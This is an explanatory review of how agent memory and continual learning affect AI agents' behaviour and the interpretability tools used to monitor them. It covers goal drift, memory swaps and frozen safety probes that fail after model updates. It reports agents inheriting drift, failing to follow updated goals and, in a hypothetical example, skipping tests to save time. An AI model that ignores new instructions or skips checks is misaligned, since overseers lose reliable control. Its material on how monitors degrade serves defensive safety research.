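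Starting from scratch, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept its drift near zero for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted during a 30-step run. The non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took on the drift and generally increased it over the next ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the takeovers in this test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might have had a weaker effect.

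Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own history. After a model had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, they edited the system prompt to change the goal to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals. These models are no longer current, and a memory store would normally return a few notes rather than a complete history. Still, a developer who updates an agent's instructions shouldn't assume that the new instructions will override its record of past work.

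The most direct test of stored memory comes from *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, in which Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents communicate freely on three simulated social platforms. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They later swapped memories between copies of this agent and 20 ordinary ones, then gave the copies 40 tasks that produced 105 personality measures.

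On their scale, 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the farthest point that the authoritarian agent reached:

| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues summarize this as the recipients moving about 60% of the way towards the donor, slightly further for memory than for persona. Measured from the ordinary agents' average, the figures are 59% for memory and 53% for persona. The scale measures an agent's distance from the average agent, not from the donor, but a plot of the main components places the recipients between the average agent and the donor.

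The authoritarian agent had written its own memory, so the notes presumably reflected its persona as well as its experiences. Giving them to another agent may therefore partly amount to giving it a persona prompt. All 20 pairs also used the same donor, and a less extreme one might have had less influence.

The researchers also gave one ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history, then restarted the simulated world. The donor had stopped acting by then, and the recipient also took no actions in 24 hours, whereas an unmodified copy of the recipient took 49. This shows that the stored state affects an agent's behaviour in use as well as its answers to tests, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the memory from that of the conversation history.

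### Activations with and without memory

None of these results shows how memory affects internal representations. Geng and colleagues explicitly leave internal representations to future work. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored user information shifts the reasoning that models write out, but it doesn't claim to measure what happens inside them.

Alisch and colleagues used probes for 11 emotions and 241 character traits. They ran the agents' messages through two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, and probed those models' activations. The scores therefore describe what a message expresses, not the state of the agent that wrote it. The agent's growing memory can't directly affect the probes, but they could become less accurate if the memory changes how the agent writes. The researchers fixed the probe directions in advance and didn't refit them on the agents' messages.

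In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues gave agents professional tasks together with irrelevant notes about the user's private life. In one scenario, a note that the user skims novels led the agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a product catalogue. Across eight models, such notes worsened 38 to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5 to 12% for neutral notes. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible.

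For Llama 3.3 70B, they recorded the activation at the point where the model chooses the setting, with notes (a_M) and without them (a_∅). They also computed a direction v from explicit instructions, for example by subtracting the average activation under "be cautious" from the average under "be hasty". They then measured how far the notes had moved the activation along v:

projection = (a_M − a_∅)·v / ‖v‖

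If the notes move an activation by (3, 4) and v is (2, 0), the projection is 3.

For all five kinds of bias, biased notes moved activations further along v than neutral notes did, especially in later layers. Steering in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The researchers had found v with explicit instructions, and their explanation of it therefore also held when the same tendency came from memory.

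The test was fairly easy, though, because each scenario had only five or six biased notes and the researchers had computed v on the same set of tasks. The projection also ignores the 4 in the example, so it can't show whether memory changed the representation in other ways.

Mao and colleagues used transcoders to look for the features that a model uses to write, manage and read notes. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they reproduce the output of an MLP instead of an activation. In Qwen3-8B, writing and reading both relied on a cluster of about ten features near layer 34. The most common feature in this cluster was also among the top five for every operation in a second memory system, A-MEM. The features for managing notes carried over less well, and in the 14-billion-weight model the two systems shared none of their top 30.

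In 193 cases where the final answer was incorrect, a method using these features identified the faulty operation 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the log, a difference of about six cases. Without refitting, the method identified the faulty operation in 68.3% and 72.5% of failures on two other benchmarks.

Another of their experiments suggests that models represent a memory note differently from other text. The researchers subtracted the activations without memory from those with memory to get a direction, then did the same with identical facts presented as plain context. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.736, whereas two halves of the same data gave 0.942. Steering with the memory direction shifted the balance between the supplied answer and the model's own knowledge by 2.30 on memory prompts, but by 1.02 the opposite way on plain-context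 prompts. The signs are hard to reconcile with some of the other steering results, so the difference between the two shifts is more informative than the direction of either. This difference suggests that researchers should test an explanation on prompts that present text as memory, even if it already works on the same facts without that label.

Neither study tracked how a model represents a concept such as factuality as its memory store grew. With an open model, this would be straightforward to test by inserting 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 notes before the same questions, then applying one frozen probe and refitting another at each size. The notes should come from real use, which is hard to arrange before a model's release.

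### Simulating months of experience

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on agents that keep learning after release, argues that accumulated memory will make pre-release tests less informative. Developers can now run a model through thousands of automated scenarios, but after months of use an agent has a large store of memories that was absent from those tests. The main point, credited to the researcher Alex Mallen, is that developers may be able to generate a store of the same size but will find it much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real one.

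This is because the store after 100 sessions comes from applying the update formula U 100 times, and each conversation depends partly on notes from earlier ones. Suppose a coding agent notes in its first week that some tests are unreliable. In the second week it therefore skips them, and in the third it records that skipping tests saves time. Someone inventing notes one by one might include that last note, but the rest of their store probably wouldn't reflect the history behind it.

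This is as much a problem for explanations as for tests of behaviour. A probe that works with invented notes may still fail with real ones, as it may in any context where it hasn't been tested.

How serious the problem is depends on what a developer needs to predict. Alisch and colleagues ran their main world ten times from identical starting conditions. Of 37 measures of the society as a whole, 32 were stable across the runs. But while 544 different pairs of agents formed a lasting connection in at least one run, only 23 pairs did so in four or more. Simulation may therefore give a decent estimate of how often a probe fails across many agents, without revealing which agents it will fail on. (A closed world that runs for about 70 hours is also much easier to repeat than months of contact with real users.)

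The post suggests testing agents at regular intervals after release, though this would be expensive. It also expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be enough if memory consists of text and can't move an agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested.

### Reading, removing and replaying notes

Developers don't need to predict the context that text memory will produce, because they can save it and test the probe on it. If the weights are fixed, replaying the same input produces the same activations, apart from rounding. A researcher can copy the context of a real session, apply the probe, delete the notes and apply it again. Any difference between the two results comes from the notes. Adding questions with known answers to the copy would also show whether the probe's output had switched signs. Alisch and colleagues used a similar method to test behaviour. They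 saved each agent's complete state at checkpoints and tested the copies, so the tests never affected the running world.

The copy has to be complete, as a case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) illustrates. An agent called Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5, began to treat Paul as somebody else after a series of automatic check-ins. Replaying the recovered conversation with Paul's persona instructions in place didn't reproduce the problem, and neither did any of the related tests (0 failures in 46).

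The failure occurred because the software sent the instructions describing Paul only at the start of a session and left them out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this omission, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the instructions every time. Restoring the instructions fixed every session in which Fraile Navarro tried it. Someone who could see only the visible conversation would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

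Reading an agent's notes is much weaker evidence of how they affect its answers than replaying them. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions for which the retrieved memories were accurate and relevant, so a person checking them for errors would have found nothing to remove. Adding the memories still reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and whenever a correct answer became wrong, the new answer followed the memory. The percentages are consistent with a test of 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

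Geng and colleagues got a similar result when they masked the sentences most closely related to each political question. On a selected set of questions, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83 to 90% after reading them with the related sentences masked. The influence seems to have come from the texts as a whole, so someone looking for the responsible passage might not find one.

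Deleting a note doesn't necessarily undo its past influence either. If a developer removes the coding agent's original note about unreliable tests, the later note that skipping them saves time is still in the store. To find out how the agent would behave if the first note had never existed, the developer would have to replay every session since, including how users would have reacted to replies they never received.

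Despite these limits on what inspection can reveal, researchers can still recheck an explanation on the context actually in use. This is a good answer to the problem of simulation for a developer with access to the weights, though it requires suitable test questions and possibly a separate check for each user's memory store.

A developer can copy, delete and replay stored hidden states, but can't read them to decide which ones to check. They are also tied to the model that computed them, so an old vector may have a different effect after the model's weights are updated, whereas a text note keeps the same wording. The same concern applies to memory held in trained tables, where learning changes the stored numbers themselves.

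## Continual learning that changes weights or memory tables

A researcher can study an agent's text memory by deleting a note and replaying the session. The effects of learning that changes a model's weights or memory tables are harder to isolate. The same short prompt, with nothing else in the context, may produce different activations this month than it did last month, so a probe can fail even on the kind of question it was trained on. This change in activations after an update is called drift, and its size is a poor predictor of whether a probe still works.

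### Where a model can store what it learns

The most direct way to teach a released model something new is to continue training it on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change every weight, but this takes a lot of computing resources when a model has billions of weights, and a developer who wanted to give each user a personal version would have to store a full copy of the model for each one.

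Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is much cheaper. It leaves each weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, C and D, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + C·D

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, C has 16 columns and D has 16 rows, so together they have 131,072 entries. Researchers call this pair an adapter. A developer can keep the adapter separate and remove it later, or merge it by permanently adding the product of C and D to W. The low rank limits the number of directions in which the update can move activations, but it doesn't limit how far the update can move them in those directions.

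Some recent models also contain a large lookup table. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) describes the one in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 320 million rows of 160 numbers each. This table is called an n-gram memory because it is indexed by short sequences of tokens, or n-grams. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into the addresses of 16 rows, and the second layer adds information from those rows to the residual stream. If learning changes only some of the rows, the model's activations stay exactly the same on any text that uses none of the changed rows.

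Test-time training makes learning part of reading. A layer of this type keeps a small matrix S and updates it as the model processes the text. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, gives the rule for a closely related family of layers called DeltaNet:

S ← S − β·(S·k − v)·kᵀ

The layer computes the key k, the value v and the step size β from the current activation. The matrix S returns S·k for this key, and the rule moves that output towards v by taking one step of gradient descent on half the squared error. Test-time training allows other objectives. If S starts as the row (0, 0), with k = (1, 0), v = 4 and β = 0.5, the first update changes it to (2, 0), and a second update with the same key, value and step size changes it to (3, 0). At later tokens, the layer reads the matrix by multiplying it by a query vector.

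In layers like these, S has features of both context and weights. It multiplies vectors, as a weight matrix does, and an error-correcting rule trains it. But the model computes S from the context using fixed weights and normally clears it at the end of the text, so replaying the text produces the same S. Until S is cleared, its effect is part of f_C(x). The implicit weight updates that Dherin and colleagues derived are a mathematical description and are never stored, whereas S is held in memory, and a developer could save it for the next session. The same prompt would then produce different activations in that session, just as it would after a change to the ordinary weights. For a frozen probe, how long a state lasts therefore matters more than whether it is called an activation or a weight.

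### Three ways to learn seven tasks

Wu trained the 48-layer model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on seven tasks in sequence. Each task was to put words into the right grammatical form in one language, from Northern Sami to Amharic, and had 5,000 training examples. In one copy of the model, Wu changed only the memory table rows that the examples addressed. In a second copy, Wu trained one adapter across all seven tasks. In a third, Wu trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

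After each task, Wu gave the model the same 128 maths problems and 64 programming problems, which had nothing to do with the tasks. The measurements below concern the last token of each prompt, just before the model converts its activation into token scores:

drift = √( Σ‖h_after − h_before‖² / Σ‖h_before‖² )

If an activation of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (3, 5), the difference has length 1 and the drift is 20%.

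| What learning changes | Maths drift after 1 task | Maths drift after 7 tasks | Code drift after 1 task | Code drift after 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table rows | 25% | 26% | 13% | 15% |
| A new adapter per task, merged | 45% | 64% | 25% | 35% |
| One shared adapter | 46% | 97% | 25% | 39% |

Only the table's drift roughly levelled off after the first task. Later tasks still changed the maths activations, but these changes largely cancelled each other out. The squared final drift was 15% of the sum of the squared changes from the seven tasks, compared with 41% for the merged adapters and 56% for the shared adapter.

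The comparison probably favors the table, because the table also learned less. After training on Northern Sami, the model with table updates got 13 of 64 test words right, while the models with adapters got 31 or 32. At the end of the sequence, the model with table updates had 57% accuracy over all seven tasks, compared with 69% for merged adapters and 66% for the shared adapter. Comparing drift at equal levels of learning would be fairer. The results also come from one training run with one order of tasks.

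The drift percentage doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten about maths. Correct answers fell from 71 to 32 out of 128 with the shared adapter, which caused 97% drift, but rose to 94 with merged adapters, which caused 64% drift. Much of the change seems to be about format, since the scoring program couldn't read the final answer in 56 cases before training, 96 with the shared adapter and 33 with merged ones.

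Drift on maths and code also did not predict how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks. Wu therefore measured drift again on each task's own test prompts, starting from when the model had finished learning that task. The table drifted by 39% on average, about as much as the shared adapter (38%) and more than the merged adapters (30%). Forgetting, measured as the rise in prediction loss on the correct answers, followed the same order: 0.31 for the table, 0.30 for the shared adapter and 0.16 for the merged adapters. Across 18 combinations of task and method, the rank correlation between this drift and forgetting was 0.85. It was 0.71 in a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B.

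Part of that correlation may reflect time, because more training followed the earlier tasks, during which their activations could drift and the model could forget them. But for the table, the difference between the two kinds of input has a clear cause. Prompts from all seven tasks share some rows, such as those for the chat format, and training on later tasks rewrites those rows. A researcher checking whether an explanation is still valid should therefore measure drift on the inputs that the explanation is about. For example, stable activations on maths problems are weak evidence that a probe for medical questions still works.

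### A table that keeps its original values

In this experiment, learning overwrote the original table rows. Wu's follow-up leaves the table as it is and stores changes in a separate patch, which the model adds to the table when it reads. A small network, the writer, processes each new passage and produces a target v and a gate β, between 0 and 1, for each row that the passage addresses. If one token addresses the row, its patch Δ changes as follows:

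Δ ← (1 − β)·Δ + β·v

When several tokens address the same row, the method averages their effects. With v = 4 and β = 0.25, a patch that starts at 0 goes to 1, then to 1.75, and never exceeds 4. Writing to a patch requires only a forward pass, with no gradients, and clearing the patch restores the original model. Wu describes the method as a DeltaNet whose keys are row addresses and whose state never resets, so it is close to a test-time training layer with a permanent memory.

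Wu ran the same seven tasks again, with 35,000 writes in total. Accuracy on a task fell by an average of only 0.26 percentage points between the end of that task and the end of the sequence, compared with 7.29 for the earlier table updates. But the model had little to forget, because writing a task's examples into the patch made it slightly worse at the task (12 fewer correct answers out of 448 over all tasks), and it could reproduce only 23% of a sample of the examples.

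The method did better on news. With an earlier report on the same event in memory, the model assigned each token of a later report about 7% more probability, on average, than with an empty memory. A stored report on a different event produced nearly two thirds of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Drift was 42% on maths and 24% on code, larger than with the earlier table updates. But every change belongs to a known row, so Wu could trace the source of the maths drift. The maths prompts all end with "Solution:" and a line break, and every training example contains "Input:" and a line break. The model therefore reads the same eight rows for both, the ones for a colon followed by a line break. By the end, the patches on these rows were 4 to 10 times as long as the original rows.

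Setting the eight patches to zero reduced the maths drift from 188% to 3% at the second layer and from 42% to 19% at the output. So training on Sami word forms had changed the activations for maths problems largely through punctuation. Zeroing the patches also removed a small improvement in how well the model predicted maths solutions.

For this writer, clearing rows afterwards gives the same patch as never having written to them. Wu also tested a writer that reads the current memory while processing new text. With that writer, an old entry can influence later ones, and the influence remains after the old entry is deleted, as it does with text memory.

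### Drift and a probe's margin

The output matrix, which turns the final activation h into token scores, stayed frozen in all of these experiments. Wu can therefore calculate exactly how drift affects a choice between two tokens. If their rows in the matrix are u and u′, the first token's score leads the second's by (u − u′)·h, plus a constant. When drift adds e to the activation, the lead changes by (u − u′)·e. The model loses a learned answer only if this change reduces the answer's lead to zero or below.

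Wu applied this margin identity to tokens, but the algebra carries over to a frozen linear probe. If the activation changes from h to h + e, the probe's score changes from w·h + b to

w·h + b + w·e

Suppose the activation has length 10 and drifts by 26%, so e has length 2.6. The probe direction w has length 1, and the score is 1.5 above the threshold. If e points directly against w, the score falls by 2.6, and the probe's classification flips whenever e is within about 55° of that direction. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so a random drift of this size typically moves the score by only 2.6/√4,096, or about 0.04. Even a random drift of 97% would typically move it by only 0.15.

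The size of the drift therefore doesn't determine whether a probe fails. Wu's own measurements of token scores illustrate this. With table updates, maths activations drifted by 26%, and in 4 of the 10 prompts where the first token of the reference answer had originally been in the lead, another token overtook it. With the shared adapter, code activations drifted by 39%, and this happened in none of 60 prompts. (The leads may have been larger on code to begin with.)

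Treating real drift as random is too optimistic, however, because training changes a model in directions that matter for the training data, and a probe may use those same directions. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) took a single gradient step on true and false statements in a Qwen model with half a billion weights. They compared the average shift in activations with a steering vector built separately from such statements. In late layers the cosine similarity reached about 0.58, whereas random vectors would have a similarity close to 0. In the example above, a drift with a cosine of −0.58 to w would lower the score by 1.51, just enough to overturn the verdict.

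*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found a similar tendency in models with a steering direction built into their weights. Later fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along that direction as along random ones. The steering often became less effective, even though fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the original edit. Checking only whether the edit was still in the weights would have missed this loss of effectiveness.

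### Frozen probes on updated models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on updated models. The probes came from two chat models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, and detected content such as harmful requests and personal data. Duan updated the models in twelve ways. Some were forms of quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, and the others were LoRA fine-tuning.

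Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in under 4% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54%, and in about one case in seven it left the AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Merging an adapter or keeping it separate made almost no difference, as expected, because W + C·D is the same matrix either way. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all updates. The most robust probes, which distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, had large drops in 8%. Many of the 2,520 cases differ only in the layer or the sample used to train the probe, so these percentages describe a few setups in detail and are not failure rates to expect elsewhere.

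Most of the damage was repairable. In a sample of 42 cases, refitting the probe on labelled activations from the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs both versions of the model on the same prompts and fits a matrix A such that

A·h_new ≈ h_old

The old probe then takes A·h_new as input. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, although a case counted as fixed if its AUROC recovered by just half of the loss or rose above 0.70. The method assumes the updated model should represent each prompt as the old one did. If an update changed what the model treats as harmful, the matrix could remove part of that change from the probe's input.

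A deployed probe can also fail in ways that matter to users while its AUROC barely changes, because AUROC doesn't measure performance at the specific threshold the probe uses. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with updated public versions. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

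A shift that all prompts share is enough to produce this pattern. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If all scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. If harmful prompts shift by the same amount, AUROC stays the same and a new threshold is enough to correct the false-alarm rate. The developer can set it using only a stored set of known harmless prompts. In the nine comparisons from the first part of the study, where most of the failures occurred, resetting the threshold this way brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

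Fine-tuning can also rotate a direction without removing the information it represents. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. In each version, Nabi fitted a direction separating 200 reasoning prompts from 200 factual questions. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 across layers, with a minimum of 0.17. The best refitted probe still had an AUROC of 1.00, the same as before the training.

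This low similarity shows that the best direction changed, but the old one may still have worked. At layer 18 of the original model, the two groups' average scores were 39.5 apart. If the line between the groups' averages turned until its cosine with the old direction was 0.45, their average scores on the old probe would still be 17.8 apart. That might be enough to separate the groups, depending on how much scores vary within each one. In the original model, two methods found directions with a cosine as low as 0.73 at one layer, although both directions separated the groups almost perfectly. The groups were also easy to tell apart, since a classifier using only the words in the prompts got 96% right. Applying the old direction to the new model, as Duan does, is a more informative test than comparing angles.

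### Old dictionaries on new models

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse one after the model is updated. This sometimes works well. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It inserted autoencoders trained on the base version into the instruction-tuned version. At every layer tested except the deepest, they affected the model's predictions in nearly the same way as autoencoders trained on the tuned version.

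Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested a harsher case by training two small models for five rounds, each time only on text that the previous round's model had written. Control models received the same amount of training on real text. Over the five rounds, the original dictionaries' reconstructions of the self-trained models' activations grew worse relative to those for the controls. In Gemma 2, this gap was largest in the deepest of the three layers tested.

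Training the dictionaries further on the new activations closed most of the gap in reconstruction. But in the smaller model, Pythia-160M, only the probes that used all features recovered. Probes that used just the one, two or five most useful features remained worse than in the control, which means the information was still present but spread over more features.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified dictionary that allows negative amounts of a feature. Its two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first entry of an activation encodes the topic, so the first feature alone gives the topic. If both features are rotated by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), they still reconstruct every activation exactly, but recovering the topic takes both of them. A real sparse dictionary is less free to rotate, because the sparsity penalty favours some directions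 over others, so the example shows only that a dictionary's features can become less useful while it reconstructs activations equally well.

Training a model only on its own output is an extreme form of continual learning. After five rounds, Pythia's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on real text was more than twice the control's. Most of the results also compare the two kinds of training, so they don't show how well a dictionary still works after ordinary training on real text.

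A dictionary trained on the original model can also be used to measure what fine-tuning changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied the original dictionaries for a small Gemma 3 model to four fine-tuned versions, to find out which features each round of fine-tuning had changed. Because the dictionaries stay the same, any change in their output must come from the model. But if a feature has become more active, its old label may no longer be accurate.

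*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) suggests training a dictionary alongside the model as it changes. This could keep reconstruction good, but a feature's meaning might gradually change, so that a description written in January no longer fits in June. Someone would still have to reread the texts that activate the feature from time to time to check its description.

### Safety checks on a model that keeps learning

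Developers usually run safety tests and fit probes on one version of a model before releasing it, and the results are evidence about that version. If the model goes on learning, people soon use a version that nobody has tested. Text memory raises a similar problem, but the developer can at least recover the tested model by leaving the saved notes out of the context.

Old results don't automatically apply to a new version, but not every change makes them worthless. Quantization changes nearly every weight, and most of Duan's probes still worked afterward. The important question is whether developers can keep the changes harmless, undo them, or find out in time that they are harmful.

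Limiting the changes is the most obvious approach. *From Weights to Features* (2026) describes a training method that penalizes changes in the features of a frozen dictionary, so that each new task mainly affects the features it uses. In principle, a tight limit on drift can guarantee that a probe's classification stays the same. In the earlier example, with an activation of length 10 and a margin of 1.5, drift below 15% in any direction cannot reverse the classification. But Wu's table, which caused the least drift of the three methods, caused slightly more than 15% on code and well above that on maths.

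Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image classifiers and recurrent networks (an older type of network for sequences) on tasks one after another. Anchoring old representations reduced drift but made the networks worse at learning later tasks.

It may also be hard to know in advance which directions to protect. In a small transformer, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found the few directions in weight space that mattered most for a task. After 100 more training steps, the overlap between these and the directions that then mattered most had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. The evidence for such small sets of directions was weaker in larger models, and in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights the researchers couldn't distinguish them from sampling noise.

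Reversible tables let a developer undo harmful changes without having to predict which changes are safe. The developer can store each user's patch, compare versions and clear the rows that cause trouble. Wu puts the patch for a dialogue of 13,000 to 25,000 tokens at 78 to 145 megabytes before compression, which is manageable. But undoing a change helps only after somebody has noticed the problem, and it also deletes anything useful the model had learned. The forward-only table has also learned too little so far to replace fine-tuning.

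The remaining option is to recheck the probes, which Duan recommends after every update that adapts the weights. Parts of this take little work. Shire and Kim's method estimates the new false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts. In the first part of their study, it flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. It doesn't measure whether the probe still detects attacks, so a developer also needs labelled harmful prompts. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by the model's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than simpler selection methods did.

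Rechecking works best for updates that come as separate releases. Running a full set of tests after each of 35,000 writes would be impractical, especially for every user. A developer could instead collect changes for a week, test the resulting version and then release it, though the model would learn more slowly. Rechecking seems the most reliable of the three approaches because it directly tests whether a probe still works, while limits on drift and reversible tables mostly make failures rarer or easier to fix. The test prompts should include material similar to what the model has just learned, because even the memory table changed activations most on such material.
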